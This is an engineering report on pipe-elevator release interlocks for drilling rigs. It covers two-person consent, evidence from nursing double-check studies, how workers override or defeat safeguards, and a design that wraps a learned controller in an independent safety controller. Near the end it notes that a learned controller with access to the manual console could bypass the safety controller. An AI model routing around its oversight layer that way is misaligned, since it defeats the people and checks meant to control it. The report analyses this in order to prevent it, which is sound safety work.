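The remedy proposed after the accident was a foot pedal, or something equivalent, for the driller. The elevator would open only while the driller was pressing the pedal and the panel operator was commanding it to open, and neither could override the other.

| Panel operator commands "open" | Driller presses the pedal | Elevator while the joint is hanging | Elevator once the joint is on the floor |
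|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| No | Yes | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| Yes | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| Yes | Yes | Stays shut under the joint's weight | Opens |

On the *Invictus*, the operator's command was enough to open the elevator once the weight came off. With the pedal fitted, the driller would also have had to press it for the elevator to open. The driller was setting the joint down for an inspection and had no reason to release it, so the pedal would probably have prevented the accident.

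Requiring the driller's consent would not have prevented the fall if the driller had pressed the pedal by habit. In normal work, the driller lowers a joint until the spider takes its weight, sees the load on the hoist decrease, and can then consent to the release. The load decreased in the same way when the joint touched the floor. A driller used to pressing the pedal at that point would have completed the pair of consents, and the joint would still have fallen. Resting a foot on the pedal all shift would have had the same effect.

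The table also leaves out time. The operator's "yes" could be several minutes old when the driller's "yes" arrives. A better design would cancel the operator's command if the elevator failed to open within a second or two, and would accept a pedal press only if it began after a fresh command. Cancelling the failed command would have prevented this accident without involving the driller. The pedal still helps against other mistakes, such as an operator opening an unloaded elevator at the wrong moment.

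The idea of a driller's pedal predates the accident. Neuville and colleagues applied for their patent in October 2019, and one of its drawings shows the handover of a finished stand to the racking system. The drawing lists pressing a driller's pedal before the elevator releases, but the written description of that step omits the pedal.

### Driller consent on a commercial console

Expro now sells a console called CENTRI-FI, which lets one operator control several pipe-handling tools from a tablet. When a pipe handover involves the auxiliary elevator, the smaller one that brings in new joints, the console requires the driller's input before the elevator can release the pipe. Expro's *Centri-FI™ System* (2022), a data sheet for the console, lists the same function. Neither description specifies whether the driller presses a pedal or touches a screen, or how long the consent lasts.

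Rig personnel can also switch the function off, depending on the job. This may be reasonable, because some jobs have no handover that needs the driller's consent. But a company that buys the console can't assume its crews are using the protection, as the inactive software interlock on the *Ocean BlackLion* showed. The driller should be able to see when the function is off.

### The arithmetic of two consents

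Suppose that each person wrongly consents to a release once in 1,000 times. This figure and the others in the calculation are illustrative, not measurements from a rig. If the two people's mistakes are independent, the chance that both make one on the same release is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's mistakes have a common cause, such as a lamp that wrongly shows the spider as closed, and that these mistakes always occur together. The chance that both people wrongly consent becomes

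0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. That is ten times better than one person working alone, but 100 times worse than independence predicts.

If a crew opens the elevator 240 times in a shift, one person would wrongly consent about once every four shifts. Two people erring independently would both wrongly consent about once in 4,200 shifts. With the common cause, both would wrongly consent about once in 41 shifts, or every three weeks on a rig that works two shifts a day. The load would then fall unless an interlock stopped the release or something else was holding it.

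A third person misled by the same lamp would barely help. Giving one person a direct view of the slips would do far more.

Each extra consent also makes it harder to release a load when the crew needs to. If each person fails to respond to a needed release 1% of the time, and these failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

or about 2%. For a pipe elevator this usually means only a delay.

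### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested this practice with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, preparing and giving medicines among which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. In an independent double check, each nurse separately verifies details such as the drug and the dose.

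Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and nurses checking in pairs found 77.7%. Two independent nurses, each as good as a nurse checking alone, would have found about 89%. The second check therefore eliminated about a third of the misses, instead of the two-thirds expected from independent checks. About 60% of the misses would need a common cause to produce that result in the simple model above. Some of the shortfall arose because some nurses took less care when they had a partner, but assuming that only a tenth of misses have a common cause may still be too optimistic for a rig.

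Double checking helped only the experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses also found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task. A new panel operator, like the one on the *Invictus*, might similarly take less care knowing that the driller also has to consent.

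Double-checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines. A rig crew handling 20 lengths of pipe an hour has three minutes for each one, so the second person's check would have to be much quicker and more specific.

How often a double check catches an error also depends on the kind of error. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and critical care nurses with a simulated patient. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, summarises the results. Double checks caught the wrong vial every time, compared with 54% for single checks. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, double checks caught the error only 33% of the time and single checks 9%. Each group had only about 20 pairs of nurses, so these percentages are imprecise. A likely reason is that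 anyone who reads the label can spot a wrong vial, while spotting a wrong dose means doing the calculation again. On a rig, a second person can easily see that a joint is standing loose on the floor, but may not be able to tell whether the slips have a proper grip.

Evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked it to fewer errors, possibly because nurses on a busy ward often don't check independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, notes that a record of two nurses completing a check does not show that each did it separately and attentively. Similarly, a log showing that a driller pressed a pedal does not show that the driller made a separate,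 attentive check.

### Seeing the other person's answer

A second person can check without knowing the first person's answer, or can see that answer and decide whether to agree. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared the two arrangements in separate laboratory experiments, each with about 60 participants. The participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a letter E that appeared only rarely. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

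In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. Cymek found no sign of social loafing. Together, the two inspectors in a team found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone.

In the second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspectors scripted marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Seeing them made the second inspectors quicker than the first, at about 7.0 seconds per image compared with 8.9. Even so, teams found about 67% of the targets in the final quarter, while people working alone found about 36%.

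This result may be too encouraging for a driller, who has other work to do at the same time. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which participants did three tasks at once, including quality control in a simulated chemical plant. The second checkers put in substantially less effort when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, although the teams still found more defects than individuals did. A driller who is watching the hoist and talking to the floor crew is in a similar position when the panel operator asks for consent.

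Shared monitoring can also fail to improve on one person's work. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who monitored an automated system in pairs each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. To create the same expectation on a rig, each person's consents could be recorded separately and mistaken ones discussed with that person, even when the other person or an interlock prevented an accident.

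### Slips and shared mistakes

ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person rarely makes the same miscalculation but can easily be misled by the same label.

The wrong double-click on the *Ocean BlackLion* was an error of the first kind. If the elevator had also needed a second person's consent to open, it would almost certainly have stayed shut, because nobody else was expecting a release. On the *West Bollsta*, the same misleading ring caused a wrong indication on the screen and misled the floor worker, so having another person look at it would have added almost nothing.

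Habit and deference can also make the second person less useful. ISMP lists reasons double checks fail, including trusting a colleague too much, feeling unable to question someone senior, and assuming that someone else will catch any mistake. It also cites pharmacy studies in which a second check caught 95% of errors, which would reduce an error rate of one in ten to one in 200. The nursing trials suggest that a second person on a rig should not be relied on to catch that many.

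### What makes consent independent

To consent independently, each person needs their own view of the load, their own information about it, a separate control, and the authority to refuse.

*Near Miss* (2009), a safety alert from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, describes a driller who lifted a joint of casing on a thumbs-up from the floor, because pipe stacked in the derrick blocked the view of the elevator. The worker who had closed the elevator did not know that it was only partly latched, and it opened when it took the weight. The driller's decision to lift added no check of the latch, because it relied entirely on someone else's mistaken belief. Afterwards, the company planned to assign a second person to check the latch and to give the driller a clear view.

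Moving people away from the pipe can make it harder to give them separate views. Expro's *CENTRI-FI™ Consolidated control console finds success in deepwater GOM* describes a job in which one operator ran all the casing equipment from the driller's cabin, with one or two fewer people per shift than usual. Expro reports better communication and a better view of the rig floor. Keeping people clear of falling pipe is worth some loss of independence, but two people looking through the same window have the same blind spots. A camera on the far side of the spider, watched by only one of them, would restore some of the difference between their views.

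Two screens showing the same signal do not give two people separate information. One person might instead check the load on the hoist while the other looks at the slips. The wording of the question also matters. ISMP warns against holding up a syringe, naming the dose and asking a colleague to confirm it, because the colleague then tends to see what they expect. In a simulation it cites, a second nurse using a checklist caught 15% of medicines meant for a different patient when the checklist did not mention the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. The driller's screen should therefore ask what is holding the joint, rather than whether to release it, and offer "spider", "racking system" and "nothing" as answers.

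The two controls must be far enough apart that one person cannot work both, and each needs its own connection to the safety controller because a single short circuit in a shared connection could send both consents. A tablet makes separation difficult because the operator can carry it to the driller's chair or hand it over. Angelle's *Case study* describes an automated tong (the powered wrench that screws joints together) that can be run from the driller's chair or a tablet. The article is about making connections, not opening elevators, but if both release controls could likewise be worked from the driller's chair, one person could give both consents.

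The authority to refuse is the hardest of the four to build into equipment. The *Invictus* proposal prevents either person from overriding the other, but a panel operator who is new or works for a contractor may still not want to hold up the driller. Refusing should require no explanation at the time and should leave the load where it is. A supervisor could occasionally test whether the second person is still checking by staging a request they ought to refuse, with the elevator mechanically locked.

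Even a well-designed consent step will become a habit if people perform it 240 times a shift. ISMP recommends double checks only at the most vulnerable points, and the same approach would suit a rig. When reliable sensors confirm that the spider is gripping the same joint as the elevator, one person's command and the interlock may be enough. The second person is most useful when the sensors can't confirm that the load is held, for example when the racking system takes over a stand without sending a grip signal, or when a crew leaves the normal sequence to find out why a spider will not grip.

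## Overriding and defeating interlocks

Crews can bypass most of the interlocks that keep pipe held on a rig. Designers build overrides into many of them, people defeat others without permission, and some do nothing because nobody has switched them on.

*Interlock system and method for a drilling rig* (Dewald and Greening, 2020) describes a built-in override. The patented controller coordinates the slips with a tool that grips casing from the inside, so that at least one always carries the weight. Mechanical switches, which may need a key, bypass the controller and let the operator release either tool immediately. One version has a single switch that releases both.

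Unlike an override, a defeat is done without approval. In 2023 a worker in South Australia became trapped in a computer-controlled machine tool and suffered broken ribs. Inspectors found that someone had disabled the interlock on the machine's door, according to *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* (2023), an alert from the state's workplace regulator, SafeWork SA.

On the *Ocean BlackLion*, nobody overrode or defeated the software interlock. The driller had not selected the mode that turned it on.

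The load is equally unprotected in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A permit system can control overrides, but it won't detect an interlock that nobody switched on, because nobody asks permission to leave a mode unselected. Such an interlock should be on by default. Dealing with defeats requires finding out why the safeguard gets in people's way.

### Why machines have overrides

Crews need an override for maintenance and for the first joint of a run, when neither tool is gripping yet. A technician who has just repaired an elevator needs to open and close it several times while it is empty, and some tools send no signal when they close with nothing in them.

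Sensors also fail. Suppose the spider's sensor wrongly indicates "not gripping" once in 5,000 hand-overs. A crew that opens the elevator 240 times a shift would see this fault about once every 21 shifts, or about every ten days on a rig that works two shifts a day. The string would be hanging safely in the slips, but the elevator would stay shut until someone repaired the sensor or overrode the interlock. This kind of sensor failure is harmless, but it is the most likely to persuade a crew that the interlock is a nuisance.

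A second way of measuring the grip would make such overrides rarer. Dewald and Greening's controller can check the casing tool's grip from the number of turns its shaft has made, the torque on the shaft and the weight it carries. If one measurement failed, the others might still show whether the tool was holding the casing.

In an emergency, holding a load may be more dangerous than releasing it, so a lifeboat's interlock has an override behind a breakable window. A pipe elevator seldom needs an override for that reason. Most of its overrides are for faults or for routine work that the interlock's designer did not allow for.

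### Bypasses that stay on too long

Neuville and colleagues describe two kinds of bypass on rig interlocks. The first lets the operator open either tool without a signal that the other tool is gripping. The second removes every grip safeguard, so both tools can be open at once. Either bypass is harmless while both tools are empty. But the crew may forget to switch the interlock back on, and the next lift begins without it.

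The risk of leaving the interlock off grows with the number of bypasses. Suppose a crew forgets to end one bypass in 200. Running joints one at a time takes one bypass per string, so the crew would leave the interlock off about once in 200 strings. Building 300 joints into stands of three takes about 100 bypasses, so the crew would leave it off about once every two strings. Reminding people to be careful might halve that rate, but removing the need to remember would reduce it much more.

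A single-use bypass covers one step and then ends automatically. The one in Neuville and colleagues' sequencer ends when the elevator next closes. This timing is well chosen because an elevator has to close on a joint before lifting it, so the interlock is back before another load is hanging overhead.

A timer is a cruder way to end a bypass. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) advises people reviewing a plant's hazards to ask whether the time limits on bypasses are reasonable. The limit must be long enough to start the process, but any longer leaves the plant unprotected for no benefit. On a rig that handles 20 lengths of pipe an hour, a ten-minute bypass meant for one length would cover about three. Ending the bypass when the elevator next closes avoids having to guess how long the step will take.

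A single-use bypass still leaves one step without the interlock's protection. In stand-building, that step is the hand-over to the racking system. A signal confirming that the racking system is holding the stand would be better than a bypass, because the interlock could then stay on throughout.

### Managing an override

Britain's offshore safety regulator set out conditions for overriding these interlocks after several serious incidents with drilling and pipe-handling machinery. Under HSE's *Interlocks for drill floor machinery* (2006), a safety notice, companies should have management controls and a permit-to-work system to ensure that nobody defeats or overrides an interlock unless:

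- someone has carried out an appropriate risk assessment;
- the company has taken all reasonable precautions;
- the right person has authorised the override, and there is a record of it and of the assessment;
- the crew removes the override as soon as practicable.

The notice is guidance, so companies may take other action, but HSE says that those who follow it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. It mainly addresses collisions between machines, people and structures, and the objects those collisions knock loose. The conditions cover interlocks on drill-floor equipment generally and suit a release interlock well.

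For the failed spider sensor, the assessment has to identify what the missing signal normally guards against, such as slips that have closed on a collar and are not holding properly. Reasonable precautions might include clearing the floor, looking directly at the slips, and lowering the elevator slightly to see whether the slips take the weight. The driller wants to get on with the job, so someone else should authorise the override. The record should name the suspended interlock, the reason for suspending it and the event that will end the suspension. "Until the sensor is replaced" is a poor end point if the spare part is a week away, because the crew would make hundreds of releases before then.

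AIChE reports that many companies in the process industries use a bypass permit or a temporary "management of change" procedure, both of which require a hazard review and an authorised person's approval. It also recommends noting every bypassed system in the unit's logbook and discussing it at shift handover. Otherwise, the incoming shift may assume that the interlock is working.

Under HSE's notice, companies should also test interlocks regularly and keep a clear history of changes to their programs, so that nobody can modify them without authority. A small software change can disable an interlock as completely as an override switch can, but there is no key in the panel to show it.

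#### Keys and alarms

A key limits who can override an interlock only if the company knows where all the copies are. The final draft of ISO 14119, the current standard on interlocks for machine guards, lists uncontrolled spare and master keys for key-based interlocks among the "readily available objects" that people can foreseeably use to defeat them. A supervisor could keep the override key in a locked box and sign it out for one job. The panel could also hold the key until the operator restores the interlock, so an empty hook in the box would show that an override was still on.

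An alarm or a message on the driller's screen can show people who never see the box that an interlock is overridden, but alarms that sound all day lose their effect. Limiting the hoist to a quarter of its normal speed during an override might work better, because it would give people more time to notice a mistake and give the crew a practical reason to restore the interlock. It would not slow a falling pipe, so the crew would still need to keep people clear.

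#### Two people for switching outside the interlocks

Some companies also require two people whenever an interlock is out of action. *Operating outside the interlocking HV* (2020), from the grid operator TenneT, sets this rule for high-voltage installations off the Dutch coast. Interlocks there stop people from operating switches in a dangerous order, and workers may bypass them only in exceptional cases.

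Two trained people carry out the work from a written plan that lists each operation to be done with the interlocks bypassed. They check that the labels on the equipment match the plan, to avoid operating the wrong component or working in the wrong bay (a section of the installation). The person in charge stays on site or follows the work in real time, for example by video. Afterwards, the workers return the bypass key to its normal position and report that they have finished. TenneT forbids using the key for regular maintenance, because bypassing the interlocks increases the risk to people and equipment.

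This gives the second person something specific to check. Comparing a label with a plan is more like spotting a wrong vial, which pairs of nurses did very well, than recalculating a dose. A similar rule on a rig might have the second person read out which tool the driller is about to open and what is holding the pipe. Overrides for faults should be rare enough for two people to take the check seriously.

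### How often people defeat safeguards

The best-known figure comes from German metalworking companies, where safety experts estimated that about 37% of protective devices were defeated at least some of the time. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) dates the fieldwork to 2004 and 2005 and describes the study as the only systematic investigation of the subject.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) summarises the full study, which used two questionnaires. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives more of the results. Inspectors and company safety engineers completed 940 copies of the general questionnaire, mostly in a few minutes at training centres. On average, they estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated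 another 23%, a total of 37%.

The second questionnaire covered 202 cases that inspectors had found on routine visits or heard about from staff. It is better evidence of why people defeat safeguards, but it can't show how common the practice is, because it includes only machines where somebody had already done so. The 37% is therefore an average of experts' impressions rather than a count of devices.

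#### The newer survey

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people that DGUV's institute IFA ran across all industries between 2020 and 2022. The respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%.

The earlier estimate of 37% is a share of devices in metalworking, and the newer estimate of 27% is a share of machines in every industry, so together they don't show that defeat became less common. The newer estimate for the wood and metal industries was 39.6% of machines, but this doesn't show an increase either, since a machine can have several devices. If each machine had three and people defeated 15% of devices at random, about 39% of machines would have at least one defeated device. About 57% of the respondents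 thought that defeat had become less common over the previous decade, and 18.5% thought the opposite. Although these are only opinions, they are perhaps the best available evidence of a trend.

IFA recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. People who already cared about the problem may have been more likely to answer, and the estimates varied widely. The survey is good evidence that defeat is common in German industry, but its figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

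#### When managers tolerate it

Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Only 16.9% could definitely rule it out. Estimates were higher where managers tolerated the practice.

| | Managers tolerated defeat | Managers did not tolerate defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
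| Respondents reporting an accident caused by defeat | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Otto reports statistically significant links between tolerance and both defeat and accidents. Tolerance probably encourages defeat, because workers who save time and face no penalty have reason to continue. But the link with defeat may partly run the other way, since managers at a company with many defeated machines have more chances to find out about one. The accident figures show only whether an accident had ever happened, so they are not rates per worker or per year.

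About one respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, most often while installing or testing a machine. A rig crew may first see a new console during commissioning, and may learn from the technician which checks to ignore.

*GERMANY* (2022), a news item from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards and cites the survey as the source. The survey had no question about the number of injuries, so the figure must come from somewhere else.

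#### British machine shops

HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* looked at computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut parts automatically from a program. Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating the interlocks as normal. People commonly did it to set up the machine, to test a new program, and to remove metal shavings or rough edges.

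The research was a small qualitative study of small and medium-sized companies, so it can't give a national rate, but its account of motives is more useful. Operators have less reason to open the door if they can see the cutting tool with it shut. An article on the research, *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, recommends damage-resistant guards, so that operators can still see through them, and video cameras where that isn't enough.

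#### What the surveys leave out

None of these figures measures two-person release controls, and none comes from drilling. The German survey includes two-hand controls but groups them with light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. In that survey, 14.9% of respondents thought devices in this group were frequently or permanently defeated, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. This is little evidence about dual authorisation, which makes one person wait for another and may well get in the way more.

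Defeats of dual authorisation would also be harder for an inspector to find than a removed guard, because a second person who consents without looking leaves the equipment intact.

### Assessing the incentive to defeat

Most people who defeat a safeguard are trying to get a job done. In the German survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setting up and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines could not perform certain kinds of work unless someone defeated a safeguard, and that operators rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did.

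A designer can look for these motives before anyone acts on them. The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 has a chapter on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat interlocks, and an informative annex on that motivation. The standard covers interlocks on guards, so it doesn't apply directly to an elevator, but the method is easy to adapt.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of one such assessment in four companies. For one activity on one machine, the assessor notes the operating mode and the safeguard, then goes through 72 possible incentives and marks those that apply as having a slight or a significant effect. The incentives include a safeguard that blocks the view, one that gives false alarms, and a manager who ignores defeats. The result is a rating of low, moderate, significant or high for the probability that people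 will bypass the safeguard during that activity.

The same safeguard can receive different ratings for different activities. On a discharge conveyor with an interlocked enclosure, the probability of bypassing was rated high for clearing a jam but only moderate for weekly cleaning. More incentives to bypass did not always mean a higher rating. Several fixed guards at one company had only two incentives: removing the guard made the work easier, and the machine had no mode for doing the work with the guard in place. The probability for these guards was rated significant, while replacing a wire on another company's machine had 29 incentives and was rated only moderate.

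The ratings depend on judgement. The companies' safety practitioners also judged whether the ratings were accurate, which is a weaker test than comparing them with a count of real defeats. Including the operators helps because they know which safeguards slow them down. The tool is most useful for deciding what to fix first, and its ratings are not measured probabilities.

On a rig, the incentive to defeat a basic grip-sensing interlock would probably be low when lowering casing one joint at a time, because the interlock rarely interferes. It would be much higher when building stands, because every hand-over to the racking system requires a bypass. A sequencer that receives a signal from the racking system would remove that incentive, whereas stricter discipline would not.

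KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, recommends first reducing the incentive to defeat interlocks. Designers should then make defeat harder, for example with switches that respond only to a matching coded part, and program the controller to detect implausible signals. On a rig, if a spider indicates "gripping" without interruption through a whole shift of hand-overs, either it has a fault or someone has defeated its sensor. The controller could block the next lift until someone has checked.

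### Whether to allow an override at all

SafeWork SA's *Machine Guarding Factsheet* (2026) requires businesses to make bypassing or disabling guards as difficult as possible. Taken to its limit, this requirement would mean interlocks with no override, which nobody could forget to switch back on and no manager in a hurry could suspend. The German survey makes this option attractive, because if half of safety professionals know of a superior who was aware of a defeat, a manager's signature on a permit may be weak protection.

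Removing the override does not remove the crew's reason for using it. If, every ten days, a faulty sensor keeps the elevator from opening, the crew will look for another way to open it. If they find one, nobody will have assessed the risk, the next shift may not know about it, and the safeguard may stay disabled for months. A managed override is safer than a hidden defeat, but less safe than an interlock reliable enough that the crew seldom needs to bypass it. Money spent on better sensors may therefore do more good than money spent on stronger locks.

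The need for an override depends largely on whether the crew can wait for a repair. People in a lifeboat hanging from a sinking ship can't wait, so they need one. A string resting in the slips can stay there while a technician replaces a sensor. A joint hanging from the elevator is riskier to leave hanging, but the driller can usually lower it and have the crew secure it before anyone works on the elevator. In both drilling cases, an override mainly saves time.

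It is therefore best if no override at the driller's console can open a pipe elevator while it is carrying weight. Known exceptions, such as the first joint, should be steps in the programmed sequence, with single-use bypasses where no suitable signal exists. If a spider sensor fails, an authorised override could replace only that sensor's signal, for one opening. The elevator would still have to be free of load and the operator to give a fresh command.

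Two people should also confirm what is holding the pipe, because an elevator with no weight on it can still be the only thing keeping a joint upright. A switch that releases both tools at once, like the one in Dewald and Greening's patent, is hard to justify unless it works only when both are empty.

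## Fitting a release interlock around a learned controller

A learned controller that moves pipe well can still release it at the wrong time. It should therefore only request a release, and a safety controller with its own sensors and wiring should decide whether to operate the elevator's valve.

The design below, which no standard sets out, combines the sequencer and load-sensing lock used in drilling, the driller's pedal proposed after the *Deepwater Invictus* accident, and the rule that both buttons of a two-hand control must be released before the machine can start again.

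### The condition for opening

The safety controller opens the elevator only when O is 1 in

O = R · M · D · P

R is the learned controller's request, M is the measured state of the load, D is the driller's consent and P is the consent of a second person, such as the panel operator. Each is either 0 or 1, and the elevator's jaws open only when all four are 1. An engineer can test all 16 combinations on a bench, as with the positions of the sequencer's drum.

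M is 1 only if the elevator is carrying no load and the spider or racking system is gripping the joint that the elevator holds. A grip signal does not identify the joint, so the safety controller also needs a sequencer to track which joint is in which tool.

One alternative is to let the learned controller judge the state of the load itself. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested language models on a similar task. They paired each of 15 commands to industrial machines with one machine state in which the command was safe and one in which it wasn't. For example, speeding a machine up to 100 revolutions per minute was safe if its light curtain was clear, but not if something was blocking the beam.

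A pair counted only if the model got both answers right. Without the machine's state, none of the four models got more than one pair right. With it, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15, but the same rules had defined the right answers. The models were small, and stronger ones would probably do better. But no model can answer reliably without the state, because the two cases in each pair then look identical. The right response to "Open the elevator" also depends on the machine's state, and a load sensor and a simple rule can largely determine it.

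The safety controller must also be the only route to the valve. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a coating machine. The agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. On a rig, the manual console should go through the safety controller too. Otherwise, a learned controller with access to the console could use it to bypass the safety controller.

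### One release, step by step

The times in this sequence are examples, and a rig would have to set its own.

1. The learned controller sends a request that names the joint, the tool that will take it and the place. If M is 0, the safety controller rejects the request and deletes it.
2. If M is 1, the safety controller holds the hoist still, locks the spider shut and asks both people what is holding the joint.
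3. Each person answers and holds down a button. A press counts only if it begins after the request, and only for that joint in that place. It expires after five seconds, even if the person is still pressing.
4. If the load returns to the elevator, the grip signal disappears or the hoist moves, the safety controller cancels the request and both consents.
5. When all four inputs are 1, the valve opens. If the jaws have not opened within a second, the safety controller closes the valve and vents the pressure, so that no open command remains stored.
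6. Once the jaws are open, the permission ends. The safety controller accepts another request only after both people have let go of their buttons and the elevator has closed on the next joint.

The buttons and sensors send repeated messages, and if none arrives from one of them for 0.3 seconds, the safety controller treats its signal as a 0. The valve needs power to open and a spring closes it, so a cut cable leaves the elevator shut. However, if a signal is lost after the jaws have begun to open, it is usually safer to finish opening them, because the spider already holds the joint and half-open jaws could snag it when the hoist rises.

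The request must name a measured position and a tolerance, because a learned controller may miss its target. *HOIST* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to position hanging loads. On the real platform, after 30 practice runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), its sideways and forward errors still totalled 6.4 centimetres. An error of that size could keep the slips from seating properly around a pipe.

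### A request that comes too early

Suppose the learned controller is lowering the first joint of a stand into a spider. The joint weighs 900 kilograms. The hoist's load sensor reads 1,400 kilograms with the elevator empty and 2,300 with the joint hanging from it. The safety controller sets M to 1 when, for a full second, the reading has stayed below 1,450 kilograms and the spider has signalled a grip.

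| Time (seconds) | Hoist reading (kg) | Event | Safety controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1,900 | The slips are still closing, but the learned controller requests a release | Rejects and deletes the request, because M is 0 |
| 1.5 | 1,420 | The spider signals a grip | Starts timing |
| 2.5 | 1,420 | Both conditions have lasted one second | Sets M to 1, but keeps the elevator shut because there is no request |
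| 2.8 | 1,420 | The learned controller sends a new request | Asks both people what is holding the joint |
| 4.6 | 1,420 | The driller answers "spider" and presses | Waits for the second person |
| 5.2 | 1,600 | The hoist creeps upwards and takes some weight | Sets M to 0 and cancels the request and the driller's consent |
| 7.0 | 1,420 | The weight comes off again | Starts timing again |
| 8.2 | 1,420 | M has been 1 since 8.0, and the learned controller sends a third request | Asks both people again |
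| 10.1 | 1,420 | The driller, having let go, presses again | Waits for the second person |
| 10.9 | 1,420 | The second person answers "spider" and presses | Opens the valve |

At the first request, the elevator still held 500 kilograms of the joint's weight. The slips had not finished closing, so if the jaws had opened then, the joint might have slid down the hole. The early request and the hoist's movement delayed the release by about eight seconds, out of the three minutes available for each joint.

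The two people never saw the early request, because the safety controller prompts them only when M is 1. They therefore don't have to refuse requests that the safety controller can reject using a sensor. The safety controller should still record every rejection, since a rising number would show that the learned controller was getting worse.

### Simplex, runtime assurance and shielding

Control engineers have long put simple, trusted systems around complicated ones. Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller while it works and intervening before it does something unsafe. An early form is the Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) credits to Sha and colleagues. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and later to update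 control software while it was running.

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. In the traditional version, the simple controller kept control once it had taken over. Many newer versions hand control back when the danger has passed.

Shielding blocks individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces it to work that turned safety rules written in temporal logic into a filter that acts during and after learning. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a related method to restrict robot arms to collision-free movements. They demonstrated it on two kinds of robot with three learned controllers. Such a filter would not stop an arm from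 following a clear path and then dropping its load on someone.

All these methods limit what a learned controller can do, without requiring proof that its decisions are right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives this as the purpose of the Simplex approach.

The request-and-permit design is closest to shielding. Simplex lets the learned controller act until the monitor detects danger, then switches to a trusted controller, which works only if that controller can still recover. It can slow a hoist that is moving too fast, so Simplex suits the hoist. No controller can recover a pipe that has left the elevator's jaws, so the elevator has to stay shut until every condition is met.

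#### Margins on real machines

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex system on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a path. The monitor predicted where the robot was heading and switched to the trusted controller if that controller might soon be unable to recover. In an idealised simulation, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers deliberately made the main controller steer the wrong way.

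When the monitor looked one step ahead, the physical robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres from the path. Looking ten steps ahead mostly worked, though the robot exceeded the limit in some tests. With 15 steps, it stayed within 0.7 metres in every test. The researchers then used 12 steps to supervise a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and the robot stayed within about 0.4 metres of the path in three runs on an urban track. The monitor checked every action with almost no delay, taking 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 at worst.

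*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) reports a similar result. It tested a small crane whose base moved five centimetres to each side once a second, as if at sea. The system had to insert a load safely into a target area. The safety limit held only when it included a margin for the base's movement.

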